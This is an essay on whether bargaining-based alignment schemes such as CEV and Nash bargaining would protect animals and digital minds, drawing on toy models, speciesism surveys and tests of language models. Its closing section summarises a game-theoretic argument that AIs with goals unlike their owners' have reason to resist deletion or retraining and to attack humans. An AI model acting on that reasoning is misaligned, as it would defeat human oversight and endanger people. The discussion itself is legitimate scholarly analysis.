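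If Ana may keep the shed open unless they agree otherwise, the disagreement point is 10 for her and −4 for Ben. She would want at least 10 to close it, and Ben would pay at most 4, so the shed stays open and nobody pays anything.

If Ana instead needs Ben's consent, the disagreement point is zero for both. Opening the shed adds 10 − 4 = 6 to their combined utility, and the Nash rule gives each of them half of that. Ana pays Ben 7, which leaves her with 10 − 7 = 3 and him with −4 + 7 = 3. Ben does much better than before, but the pig ends up in the shed in both cases.

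Suppose meat grown without animals becomes so good that the shed is worth only 1 to Ana. With the shed open, their combined utility is 1 − 4 = −3, so closing it adds 3. If the shed is the starting point, Ben pays Ana 2.5 to close it, which leaves each of them 1.5 better off. If she needs his consent, the shed never opens and nobody pays. Again the disagreement point determines who pays but does not change what happens to the pig. Economists call this result the Coase theorem.

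None of these calculations included the pig's loss of 100. A rule that added up everyone's welfare would close the original shed, since 10 − 4 − 100 = −94, and would do so even if Ben didn't exist. It would still allow some uses of animals, because if the pig lost only 5, the total would be +1. Somebody would have to measure the pig's suffering and Ana's profit on the same scale to apply this rule, and Ana would get no compensation under it.

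The disagreement point can decide whether the shed stays open when the parties can't pay enough. Suppose the shed is worth 3 to Ana and Ben has only 2 to spend. Together they would be better off by 1 without the shed, but she won't close it for 2. If she has the right to keep it, it stays open. If she needs Ben's consent, it stays shut, because she would have to pay him at least 4 for something worth 3 to her. If no payments were possible, the disagreement point would decide even the original case, in which the shed was worth 10.

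This matters for CEV, which holds back where people's extrapolated wishes don't agree. If the AI left pig farming to individual choice, like pizza toppings, the farmers would carry on. By holding back, the AI would give Ana the right to her shed, and Ben would have to pay.

### Trades between people with different moral views

People could make such deals today. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but, "as a contractualist", doesn't think that animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. She roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents, and he directs several hundred dollars a year to the poor in return for a small inconvenience. Both think the world is better for it, and animals benefit even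 though Paul is indifferent to them.

Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade that differences in moral views make possible. He thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. If Paul agrees to give up meat in a trade with Victoria, she has to trust that he isn't eating bacon when she is away, and also that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. Contracts can help with the first worry but not the second, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. An AI that could model both of them accurately might know. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that superintelligent AI will make contracts far more reliable and negotiation far easier, so such bargains might protect many more animals than they do now. In its example, a minority could considerably improve the welfare of digital minds by bargaining, if everyone else had to give up little.

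A trade can also harm those outside it. Ord describes two colleagues who were about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign, but agree to send the money to Oxfam instead. Suppose one had planned to support a campaign for open yards for pigs and the other a farmers' lobby. If the two gifts would have cancelled out, the pigs lose nothing. But Ord observes that the deal can still appeal to both donors when each believes her own side is somewhat more effective. If the campaign for yards was in fact more effective, the deal leaves the pigs worse off.

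Ord admits that moral trades can have bad side effects, but expects the good ones to outweigh them if people of all views take part. He counts a moral side effect as bad if the trade makes things worse according to the moral views of people who weren't involved. A pig has no moral views, so a loss to the pig counts on this test only if some human objects. Ord also considers that there may be an objectively correct morality which nobody holds. He thinks trades would probably still improve things by its standards, because people's views are likely to cluster near the truth. Someone who thinks humanity has been badly wrong about farm animals for thousands of years has less reason to share his confidence.

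### How small a minority is enough?

Yudkowsky relies on this kind of bargaining when he says that vegans don't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. On Arbital, he argues that most people would probably not get "huge amounts of utility from hurting animals" once a superintelligence existed, so even a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent the harm.

Ana's shed supports him up to a point, since it closed once it was worth less to her than Ben's distress was to him. Suppose one person in a hundred objects to a practice by an amount d, and each of the other 99 gains g from it. With side payments, the practice stops if d is greater than 99g. If one person in ten objects, each objection only has to be more than 9 times as large as each other person's gain. Somebody horrified by slaughter might well care 99 times as much as her neighbour cares about the difference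 between bacon and a nearly perfect copy. But she is unlikely to care 99 times as much as he cares about his livelihood, or about a hunting tradition that he thinks gives his life meaning.

Strong concern isn't enough if the objector has too little to offer the others. In the first model the carers could never give animals more than their own budget, and a similar limit applies here. If each of the hundred people controls an equal share of resources, the lone objector can offer each of the others at most 1/99 of a share, or about 1 per cent. If the practice is worth 2 per cent of a share to each of them, they will refuse even if she offers everything she has. To end it, she would need a disagreement point that let her veto the practice. She may also object to many practices, and any resources she uses to help pigs are no longer available to help shrimp. Relieving the suffering of wild animals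 could be harder still, since it might take vast resources even if no human wanted the suffering to continue.

In a case described on Arbital, 90 per cent of people turn out to be "selfish bastards" who would enjoy owning artificial people as slaves so much that they outbid the other 10 per cent. Yudkowsky would give the project's contributors a veto for this case. If they rejected the result, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and if they rejected this result too, the AI would shut down safely.

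The check would protect the victims if the contributors cared about them. But it replaces the concern of humanity at large with that of a smaller group, and the victims still have no vote. If the contributors were indifferent to pigs, they would approve a future full of crowded pig sheds.

### People who want the harm

A good substitute for bacon reduces what a farmer gains from keeping pigs, but it doesn't change the wishes of someone who values the pigs' suffering itself. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore most plausible if few people have such wishes, or if they hold them weakly.

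According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls and Gauthier tried to exclude malice from the bargain by arguing that envy, spite and the desire for revenge are irrational because they make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. The encyclopedia's objection is that these feelings are common, so excluding them greatly narrows the theory's application. The argument also protects only the people one might cooperate with, because someone who is spiteful towards pigs can still cooperate well with other people.

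Someone can also threaten animals without disliking them. In Forethought's example, Alice has no interest in animals but can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who cares about them a lot, gives her some of his resources. The second model shows how such a threat could be profitable. Suppose the shed has become so unprofitable that running it would cost Ana 1, so she would close it if left to herself. If she can bind herself to keep it open unless Ben agrees to terms, the disagreement point becomes −1 for her and −4 for him. Closing the shed then adds 5, half for each, so Ben pays her 1.5. He loses this because he cares about the pig, yet the pig is no better off than if Ana had made no threat. If something goes wrong and she carries out the threat, the pig suffers only because Ben cared about it, since she would otherwise have closed the shed.

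Forethought argues that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, people who spent even a small fraction of the world's resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. It says it has not studied the problem in depth. Ord has a milder worry, that people might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. He thinks this would limit itself, since vegetarians would stop making offers if the offers did more harm than good. If an AI applied the Nash rule on everyone's behalf, Ben could not withhold his offers in this way. The AI would calculate what he would pay and make the deal for him, unless its designers had chosen a disagreement point that ignored harm done only for leverage.

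### Bargaining against a lottery

Thomas Cederborg objects that the disagreement point in Bostrom's parliamentary model, a lottery over who becomes dictator, gives this kind of leverage to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others. The lottery is never held, but each person's delegate has to negotiate as if it would settle the vote.

For Ana and Ben the lottery is fairly harmless. If each has an even chance of deciding about the original shed, the disagreement point is 5 for her and −2 for him, and she pays him 3.5, halfway between 0 and 7. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a few religious fanatics who want the AI to punish everyone else as severely as possible. They aren't bluffing, because they think heretics deserve it. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless the others offer them something better than a small chance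 of getting it. The others are so afraid of that small chance that they accept the certainty of a lesser punishment.

The punishment is lesser only compared with the worst a superintelligence could devise. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them to make that heretic care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

Yudkowsky's simpler example on Arbital, in which one person in a hundred would create Hell for everyone else, fits a general formula. If a fraction q of people are sadists and Hell is h times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery is worth

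(1 − q) − qh

to everyone else. This is negative when h is greater than (1 − q)/q, and ordinary people would then rather surrender the future than take their chances. For one sadist in a hundred the threshold is 99, and Yudkowsky's Hell, at 100, is just past it. A lone vegan in a hundred also had to care 99 times as much as each of the others gained. She prevails because she cares so strongly about the practice, and the sadist prevails because everyone else fears him so much.

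In the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one reader points out that the problem doesn't need such enormous numbers and could arise among five people sharing out cake and spankings if one is a sadist. Another doubts that it would matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and perhaps nobody would want eternal torture for others after reflection. Cederborg answers that the parliament will always give extra influence to whoever most wants to hurt other people, whichever group it represents. Rarity helps, since with one sadist in a million, Hell would have to be 999,999 times as bad as Heaven is good. But nobody knows of a limit on how bad a superintelligence could make things, so relying on rarity alone would be unwise.

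The minds in Cederborg's example are not parties to the bargain. The AI creates and torments them because a party will care about them, so they are in the same position as the pig in Ana's threat. Human concern is the only protection outsiders have in a bargain, but it can also make them useful as hostages.

Designers could replace the lottery with a majority vote, but Cederborg warns that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. A small group of vegans would lose its influence along with the sadists. A Nash bargain with a fixed disagreement point avoids both results. In the first model, nobody gets anything if the talks fail, so a sadist gains nothing from others' fear that he might win the lottery. He can still use his own budget to pursue what he wants, just as a carer can.

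Cederborg's own fix keeps the parliament but limits which preferences it considers. It would ignore any preference about a person unless the preference is a concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, and nobody would have to offer them concessions to give it up. But the rule protects only the people from whom the AI takes its goals. It might stop Ana from using a pig to put pressure on Ben, since her wish to distress him is a preference about Ben. If she only wants to sell the pig for bacon, her wish isn't about any of those people, so the AI would still consider it.

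The part of the rule about well-being could also cover pigs, because it doesn't require the pigs' approval. The AI would then ignore every preference about a pig except concern for its welfare. This would protect pigs even if no human cared about them. But Yudkowsky refuses to write this kind of guarantee into the AI's starting procedure, and people like Ana would have to accept it before the bargaining began.

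## Evidence on whether human agreement protects outsiders

Unless somebody writes in a guarantee beforehand, the pigs' protection depends on how much people like Ana and Ben would care about them after reflection. Researchers can't observe that. They can only record what people think now and how their views differ with age or experience, so all the evidence about extrapolated wishes is indirect. It bears on whether knowing more would make people care more about outsiders, as Yudkowsky expects if those outsiders matter, and on whether they would care enough to win a bargain.

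### How people rank humans and animals

In 2019 the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues published a scale of *speciesism*, meaning discrimination based on species membership. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) describes the scale's six statements, including "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". People rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and the researchers reverse the scores for statements that favour animals, so higher scores mean more speciesism. The 1,122 US citizens in the original research averaged about 3.6, slightly below the midpoint of 4.

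*An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* found that people who scored high on the scale also tended to show more racism, sexism and homophobia. This gives Yudkowsky a little support. If long reflection makes people less racist, and speciesism comes from similar habits of mind, reflection might make them less speciesist too. But a correlation between two attitudes doesn't show that the same reflection would change both. Even people who have thought about the question for a long time disagree. Carruthers wrote a book about animals and still gave them no rights, while Nussbaum concluded that justice protects them.

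In 2022 Caviola and colleagues asked 296 US citizens who should get a life-saving medicine when there was only enough for one patient. Some choices were between a human and a chimpanzee. The researchers described each patient as having high or low cognitive capacity, and kept the capacity to suffer the same. Participants favoured the human over the chimpanzee in every pairing, even when the chimpanzee had the higher cognitive capacity. When both patients were human, participants only slightly favoured the more capable one.

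*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews studies of this kind and concludes that people probably rank humans higher simply because they are human. People give humans more protection even when those humans cannot suffer at all. This is reassuring for Sesha and for Astrid's senile grandfather, and it fits Carruthers's claim that most people could not live by rules that denied standing to disabled humans. It is less encouraging for pigs. Learning how clever pigs are would help if people ranked them low because they thought pigs were stupid, but it may not change a ranking based on species. It could still make people care more about pigs than they do now.

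### Children, adults and sinking boats

Children seem to rank humans and animals differently from adults. Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked participants which of two sinking boats to save. Jotautaitė and colleagues report the study's results for 249 American children aged 5 to 9 and 224 adults. In some dilemmas, one boat held one human and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Others reversed the numbers, and participants could also answer that they couldn't decide.

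The scoring gives more weight to choices that sacrifice more animals. Saving one human instead of x animals scores

log₂(2x)

which is 1 point for one animal, 2 for two, about 4.3 for ten and about 7.6 for a hundred. Someone who always saves the human scores 14.96, and someone with no preference between one human and one animal scores 0. Adults favoured humans much more strongly than children did.

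The comparison shows that the ranking changes with age, but not whether the change is a correction or a mistake. One explanation is that children start out caring a good deal about animals and adults teach them not to. If so, an AI that extrapolated people's wishes might undo the teaching. However, CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more and had grown up further together, and an adult is closer to that ideal than a five-year-old in both respects. Adults may have understood something about what a person's death does to other people.

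The age difference is also less regular than the boat results suggest. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* studied about 200 people. After adjusting for whether participants approved of eating animals, it found that adults scored only 0.13 higher than children on speciesism, which could easily be chance, while adolescents scored 0.62 higher than children. People who approved of eating animals scored 0.98 higher than those who opposed it. People may value animals less so that they can eat them comfortably, or they may eat animals because they already value them less.

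*The developmental origins of moral concern* compares children's concern for 24 entities across seven age groups. Older children cared less about cats than younger children did, but more about trees, sick children and people in wheelchairs. For most of the other entities, age made no clear difference. Moral concern therefore didn't simply widen or narrow as children grew up.

Adults' answers about sinking boats may also be less bad for pigs than they look. In the bargain, Ana has to choose between a pig and some income, not between a pig and a person. Suppose she would give up 1,000,000 to save a stranger's life and values a pig's life at a thousandth of that. She would save the stranger rather than 100 pigs, and get the most speciesist score possible. Yet she would also give up 1,000 to save one pig, and the crowded sheds bring in only 10 more than the yards. Her answers to the dilemmas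 would be the same as those of someone who cares nothing for pigs.

### Concern that costs something

Changing one's diet is harder than agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults in late 2024, using a sample chosen to match the population. About 90 per cent described themselves as meat-eaters, 2.5 per cent as vegetarian and 0.5 per cent as vegan. The average of 3.6 on the speciesism scale came from a different group of Americans, but it seems likely that many Americans reject the claim that humans may use animals as they like, yet buy meat from animals kept in crowded sheds.

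This gap doesn't prove that their stated concern is insincere. A shopper who gives up pork makes the whole sacrifice herself but barely changes the number of pigs kept in sheds. In the model of carers dividing resources, the animals got far more when carers gave jointly. Voting on farming rules is closer to joint giving than shopping is, because the result binds everyone.

Voters have both approved and rejected rules to protect farm animals. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved Proposition 12, which set minimum space for laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal, and banned in-state sales of eggs and meat from animals kept in less space. In 2022 about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end factory farming, which would have held all farms to organic standards after a long transition and applied the same standards to imports.

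Most of the Californians who voted yes must have eaten meat themselves, so people will sometimes accept restrictions on their own food that they would not adopt alone. The Swiss result shows that a majority may also refuse such restrictions. The Swiss proposal was stricter, but the two electorates also had different existing laws, prices and campaigns, so these two votes do not show how much people will pay for a pig's comfort.

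A majority vote is also a poor measure of what a Nash bargain would produce, because the winners don't have to compensate the losers. We can't tell from the Californian vote whether the supporters could have afforded to compensate them. In Switzerland, the large minority that lost might still have bought some improvements for animals if it could have paid the farmers.

### Concern for minds that do not exist yet

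Digital minds are harder to study, because people have to imagine them. Since 2021 the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has surveyed attitudes to sentient AI. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that moral concern for AI welfare was surprisingly high in 2021 and had risen further by 2023. In the 2024 survey, 17 per cent of the national sample thought that sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent thought it didn't and 38 per cent weren't sure.

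In that sample, 66 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 per cent in 2021. A ban would prevent the torture of digital beings that Yudkowsky feared. But someone could support it purely to protect humans, and the survey also found that people see advanced AI as a serious risk. Support for a ban also doesn't show how people would treat sentient AI if somebody created it anyway.

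The 2024 survey offers a rough test of whether people who know more about AI also care more about it. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. This second sample was more educated and had much more experience of AI. For example, 64 per cent had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29 per cent of the national sample. But its members showed less moral concern for AI, averaging 2.51 on the survey's index against 2.94 in the national sample, and fewer of them supported the ban.

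Experience of AI does not seem to explain the gap in concern between the samples. People who read and watched more about AI tended to show more concern for it, and all the measured differences between the samples together explained only about 4 per cent of the gap. Lower concern might not be a moral failing. Only 11 per cent of the Prolific sample thought that sentient AI existed, and if today's systems feel nothing, there is less reason to worry about them. Better information can reduce concern by correcting a false belief about who can suffer. It should increase concern for digital minds that are conscious, but only if people could tell that they were.

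### Agreement as a method for AI

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems base everyday decisions on what rational people with full information and unlimited time would agree to in an ideal negotiation. Simulating that negotiation for every decision would take too much computing power, so they want AI to use shortcuts when it can. It would apply a familiar rule in a routine case and simulate the negotiation in an unusual case with high stakes.

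They suggest using the Nash product to measure how good an arrangement is. The AI should choose the method m that maximises

E[ ∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

Here xₘ is the arrangement that method m leads to, and ∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) is the Nash product of the affected agents' gains from it. C measures the resources the method uses, and E is the average over what the AI doesn't know. Putting more resources into a simulation is worthwhile only if this raises the expected product by more than it raises C.

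Whether this protects pigs depends on who counts as an affected agent. The ideal negotiation brings together "all individuals potentially affected by a decision", and crowded sheds affect pigs. But Levine and colleagues, who don't discuss animals, also describe a contract as something that self-interested agents freely opt in to because each expects to do better than with their best alternative, and a pig can't opt in. If pigs count, they add a factor to the product, which could be enough to replace the sheds with yards. If they don't, the AI reproduces the bargain between Ana and Ben.

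Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 short stories about AI assistants. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. When told to simulate a negotiation, the models gave answers that matched the researchers' own almost perfectly. This shows that models can follow the method when the affected people are easy to identify, but the researchers' answers assumed that mutual benefit decides what is right. In one story, an assistant must decide whether to search an absent colleague's archived email to save a project. A DeepSeek model listed the stakeholders as the colleague, her director, the team, the company and, indirectly, its clients. A similar list for the pig farm might include Ana, Ben, a supermarket and its customers but leave out the pigs.

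In another story, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace one flower in an absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The researchers say Hank may do it because the neighbour would agree if he could be asked. If the stranger instead wanted Hank to hurt the neighbour's dog, the neighbour might refuse at any price. But if he would accept a share of the money, the method would allow it unless the dog was also on the list.

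This proposal comes from a theory of how people actually make moral judgements. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that many moral rules are shortcuts to agreements that benefit everyone who makes them. Their theory would explain why people give more weight to the welfare of those who have more to offer them, or who have other partners to turn to. If human morality consisted only of such rules, it would probably do little for pigs, however long people reflected. But they also acknowledge in a footnote that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights.

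In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, the philosopher Harry Lloyd objects that the theory can't easily explain ordinary people's judgements about animals and future generations. His paper is one of 27 commentaries on the article, and in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) the theory's defenders accept that the commentaries help to clarify the theory's limitations. If Lloyd is right, people already have some concern for animals that doesn't depend on what animals can do for them. An AI that copied only the bargaining part of human morality would then protect animals less than people's own judgements do. His objection doesn't show how strong this concern is.

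In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin propose a modified version for AI, centred on impartial deliberation. Impartiality would help people with little bargaining power but, as Rawls's theory shows, it would not by itself include pigs.

These are researchers' designs for reaching an agreement, and nobody has agreed to them. The same caution applies to the documents that AI companies use now. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a written "constitution", and in the original version of the method the model criticises and revises its own answers against the text. Levine and colleagues credit the 2026 constitution to Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and the company. OpenAI writes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A sentence protecting animals in either text would be evidence of what the company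 wants its models to do, and might well affect how they treat animals, but it would not be evidence that the public had agreed to it. The company could also remove it.

Anthropic came closer to a public agreement in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Even in an exercise like this, pigs gain only if a participant proposes a rule to benefit them and enough others vote for it. The participants also voted with the views they already had, so the result can't show what they would have supported after long reflection.

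### Language models and harm to animals

Language models learn from human writing, and developers then adjust them using human or AI judgements. Their answers therefore give a distorted picture of human opinion. The answers also matter in their own right, because an AI that had to work out people's considered wishes might start from judgements like these.

Jotautaitė and colleagues collected 1,003 statements in which a speaker takes some use of animals for granted, such as praising the softness of a pigskin jacket. They asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classed 86 per cent as speciesist but only 34 per cent as wrong. The models classed statements about using animals for fur as wrong most often, at 49 per cent, and statements about using them for meat least often, at 28 per cent. This matches Western custom, in which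 fur is controversial and meat is normal.

Because every statement in the test was speciesist by design, a model that called everything speciesist would have scored perfectly on recognition. The second figure measures moral error only if one already accepts that wearing pigskin is wrong. But together the two figures suggest that recognising a practice as speciesist need not lead to condemning it.

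More capable models did not generally condemn more of the statements. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet called 30, 19 and 21 per cent of them wrong, and Google's Gemini models condemned fewer with each version, although a reasoning model from DeepSeek condemned 8 percentage points more than the company's ordinary chat model. Jotautaitė and colleagues take the overall pattern as weak evidence against the idea that aligning AI with human interests will automatically align it with animals' interests. It is even weaker evidence about human reflection, because upgrading a model is different from giving a person longer to think, and developers may have trained the newer models to avoid taking sides. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may answer differently.

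When asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, four models wrote approving or neutral continuations 59.4 per cent of the time on average, although one Gemini model objected to 71.1 per cent of the prompts. For cats, dogs and dolphins, the models refused 95 per cent of the time. The researchers found justifications of violence in 19.4 per cent of the answers about farmed animals and 0.6 per cent of those about the others. Being farmed does not make a pig suffer less than a dog, so the difference reflects which animals people are fond of, as Cohen's secondary standing does.

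Instructions can change such answers. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT models produced text favouring harm to animals even when nobody tried to trick them into it, but that a prompt opposing speciesism partly corrected this, especially in GPT-4. Developers could therefore make a model more protective, or just as easily less protective, without any change in public opinion.

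Compared with people, the models were less speciesist on some tests and more speciesist on others. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave seven models the questions that Caviola and Wilks had put to humans. All seven scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on the speciesism scale, below the human average. But when choosing whom to save from sinking boats, they nearly always chose one human even over 100 animals, and they favoured humans more strongly than adults did.

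The medicine dilemmas may explain the contrast. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal cognitive capacity, all seven models showed no preference between them. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven favoured it. The preference for humans in the boat dilemmas may therefore reflect an assumption that humans were more capable. However, Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that the wording of the dilemmas may have drawn attention to capacity, and that these questions may have appeared in the models' training data.

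If models do weigh capacity this heavily, chimpanzees would benefit and Sesha would be worse off. Nearly all the models also favoured the more capable of two humans, much more strongly than people did. People's ordinary preference for humans protects Sesha in a way that these models' answers do not, though Nussbaum would not accept that preference as a reason to deny pigs justice.

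## When bargaining power shifts: created minds and unequal humans

How much pigs benefit from human concern also depends on which humans are concerned. CEV gives every living human an equal share of influence, so if half of humanity cares about pigs, they hold half of the influence. But if people belong in the extrapolation base because the builders need their cooperation, as Habryka argued, it is hard to see why the shares should be equal, since the builders need a chip manufacturer's cooperation far more than a shepherd's.

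### Equal shares or shares by power

In the 2025 discussion of *Moral Alignment*, the commenter who disputed Habryka's reading of CEV also argued that if CEV is a bargain among the people who have to coordinate, AI company employees and heads of state will probably have far more weight than anyone else. The commenter knew of no bargain that had given everyone in the world equal weight, and expected a few powerful people, some representing nations, to agree on an ad hoc division.

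Habryka replied that people are most likely to agree on one share for each living human. He would not quibble about the details, because almost any orderly division is far better than a fight over world domination. More complicated weights are harder to agree on and make it more tempting to build the AI first. People will also want to check the AI's instructions, which is easier if the principle is simple. He thought a very unequal division would alarm everyone else and start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

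This gives powerful people a reason to accept equal shares only if they expect to do badly in a race. A commenter on Arbital argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the obvious scheme gives each person just enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. Equal shares would instead take influence from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who could cause trouble in response.

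Suppose 100 people have 100 units to divide, and one of them, a company founder, could race to build her own AI. If she races, she has a 1 in 10 chance of taking everything, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If she values every unit equally, racing is worth 10 to her, so she will refuse an equal share of 1. If the race is the disagreement point, the Nash rule gives her 10.9 and everyone else 0.9. An infant also gets 0.9, because the rule gives each party the same gain. But a scheme that gave people only enough to stop them from defecting would give the infant nothing.

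The commenter accepts that AI may make people who only want happy, normal lives too rich to fight over shares. If the founder's utility is the square root of her share, racing is worth a tenth of √100, or 1, which is the same as an equal share, so she gains nothing by racing. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and someone who wants to end suffering everywhere, or to spread a religion, may value the hundredth unit as much as the first. Equal shares are least likely to satisfy people with large moral ambitions, who may include the pigs' most determined supporters.

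Unequal shares of influence would make the pigs' prospects depend on fewer people, though they would not necessarily make those prospects worse. Suppose that half of the 100 people care about pigs, and that one person holds half of all the influence while the other 99 divide the rest equally. The people who care about pigs would then control about three quarters of the influence if that person is one of them, and about one quarter if not.

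The reply to the commenter on Arbital opens with a doubt that it will satisfy them, and refers them to the page's sections on powerless people and on "selfish bastards". The section on powerless people gives decency and a simple boundary as reasons for equal shares, but neither reason shows that a powerful person would do better by accepting an equal share. The defence of equality therefore needs to appeal to fairness as well as coordination.

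### Minds made to be owned

In Yudkowsky's example, the "selfish bastards" are the 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity who would gladly own artificial people as slaves. He thinks the usual reasons for giving everyone an equal share no longer hold in that case. The project's supporters cannot appeal to fairness towards the 90 per cent without also considering fairness towards the slaves, and the example assumes that the 90 per cent did not support the project.

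Under Yudkowsky's remedy, the project's contributors can veto the result. If they do, the AI tries a fallback that leaves out any part of a person that would show no concern for others if it had unchecked power. The contributors can veto that too. Yudkowsky adds rules to keep the veto from distorting anyone's wishes, including one that has the AI delete any worry an extrapolated person has about the veto.

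The AI weights contributors by how much they contributed. They can accept or reject a result but not amend it. The AI also removes any thought that they might prefer the fallback, because their job is to judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better.

Yudkowsky imagines Alice protesting that a fair fallback must include the part of her that would ignore everyone else. He answers that she has no grounds for complaint, since that part of her sees nothing wrong with acting unilaterally.

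The artificial people still have no vote. The contributors act as something like their guardians, but have no duty to protect them and can stop only what they themselves find intolerable. A trustee in Scanlon's sense would object on the artificial people's behalf to any arrangement that burdened them too heavily. The contributors judge by their own considered values, so they might reject a future of tortured slaves but accept one of contented slaves. Weighting by contribution also brings back unequal power, because a rich funder could have more influence over the slaves' fate than thousands of people who gave nothing.

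The filter in the fallback could protect the artificial people better, because it removes indifference from the base before anyone votes. How well it protects them depends on who counts as "others". Suppose Carl, given unchecked power, would give every living human a fair share and keep a thousand digital servants for himself. If "others" means other humans, Carl passes the filter and the servants gain nothing. If it includes artificial people, the AI discards the part of Carl that would enslave them. But then it may also include pigs, and the AI would have to discard the part of Ana that is indifferent to the sheds. Arbital does not define the word, and whoever defines it will decide a large part of the question about standing that Yudkowsky wanted to leave to humanity.

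Giving created minds a share might not protect them either. Under Moret's rule, they would join the base as soon as they existed. But Carl could design servants who want only to serve him, and their extrapolated wishes might then support the arrangement. Someone who wanted more votes could also create minds that agreed with him. A person who wants to exploit a pig has far less control over what it wants. A rule about which minds people may create would be more useful than giving those minds a vote afterwards.

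### AI systems that can bargain

Yudkowsky's artificial people depend on human sympathy because they have no power. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that do have power. These systems have roughly human-level abilities, and their goals differ from their owners'. They are strong enough to do great harm but cannot be sure of winning a fight.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to delete or retrain a system that uses computing power for the system's own purposes, and the system has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can leave the other alone or attack it, meaning try to disempower it permanently.

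| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other holds back, it brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. The threat of legal punishment doesn't deter an AI that already expects deletion. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

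Salib and Goldstein first consider protecting AIs from the worst treatment, such as by giving them a right not to be deleted. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* compares this with the right of some animals not to suffer needless harm. With such a right, AIs might get a payoff of 1,500 by obeying humans who exploit them, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans would get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement works. Humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Such protection also burdens humans, so AIs have reason to doubt that it will last.

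One proposal is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power, and either side could go to court if the other failed to deliver. If each side gains 3 from every trade, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than it could get by attacking. Both sides would therefore have a selfish reason to keep the peace.

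The result depends on trade lasting long enough. Salib and Goldstein say that if future gains counted for less, peace would generally just require more rounds. This is too optimistic, because if trade has a fixed chance of breaking down after each round, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance, which is less than 5,000 if the chance is above 0.06 per cent. If each trade yielded 300 instead of 3, the chance could be as high as 6 per cent. Salib and Goldstein describe their numbers as schematic, and nobody knows which figures are realistic.

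Even when peaceful trade is worth more to both sides, attacking remains the best response to an attack. If trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, a player should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 30,000, about 4 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore value legal rights partly as a signal that humans intend to cooperate. They acknowledge that a game other than the prisoner's dilemma might describe the starting point better. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a 2025 post that takes up their model, calls it a notable exception in a field with almost no formal analysis of dealings between humans and AIs.

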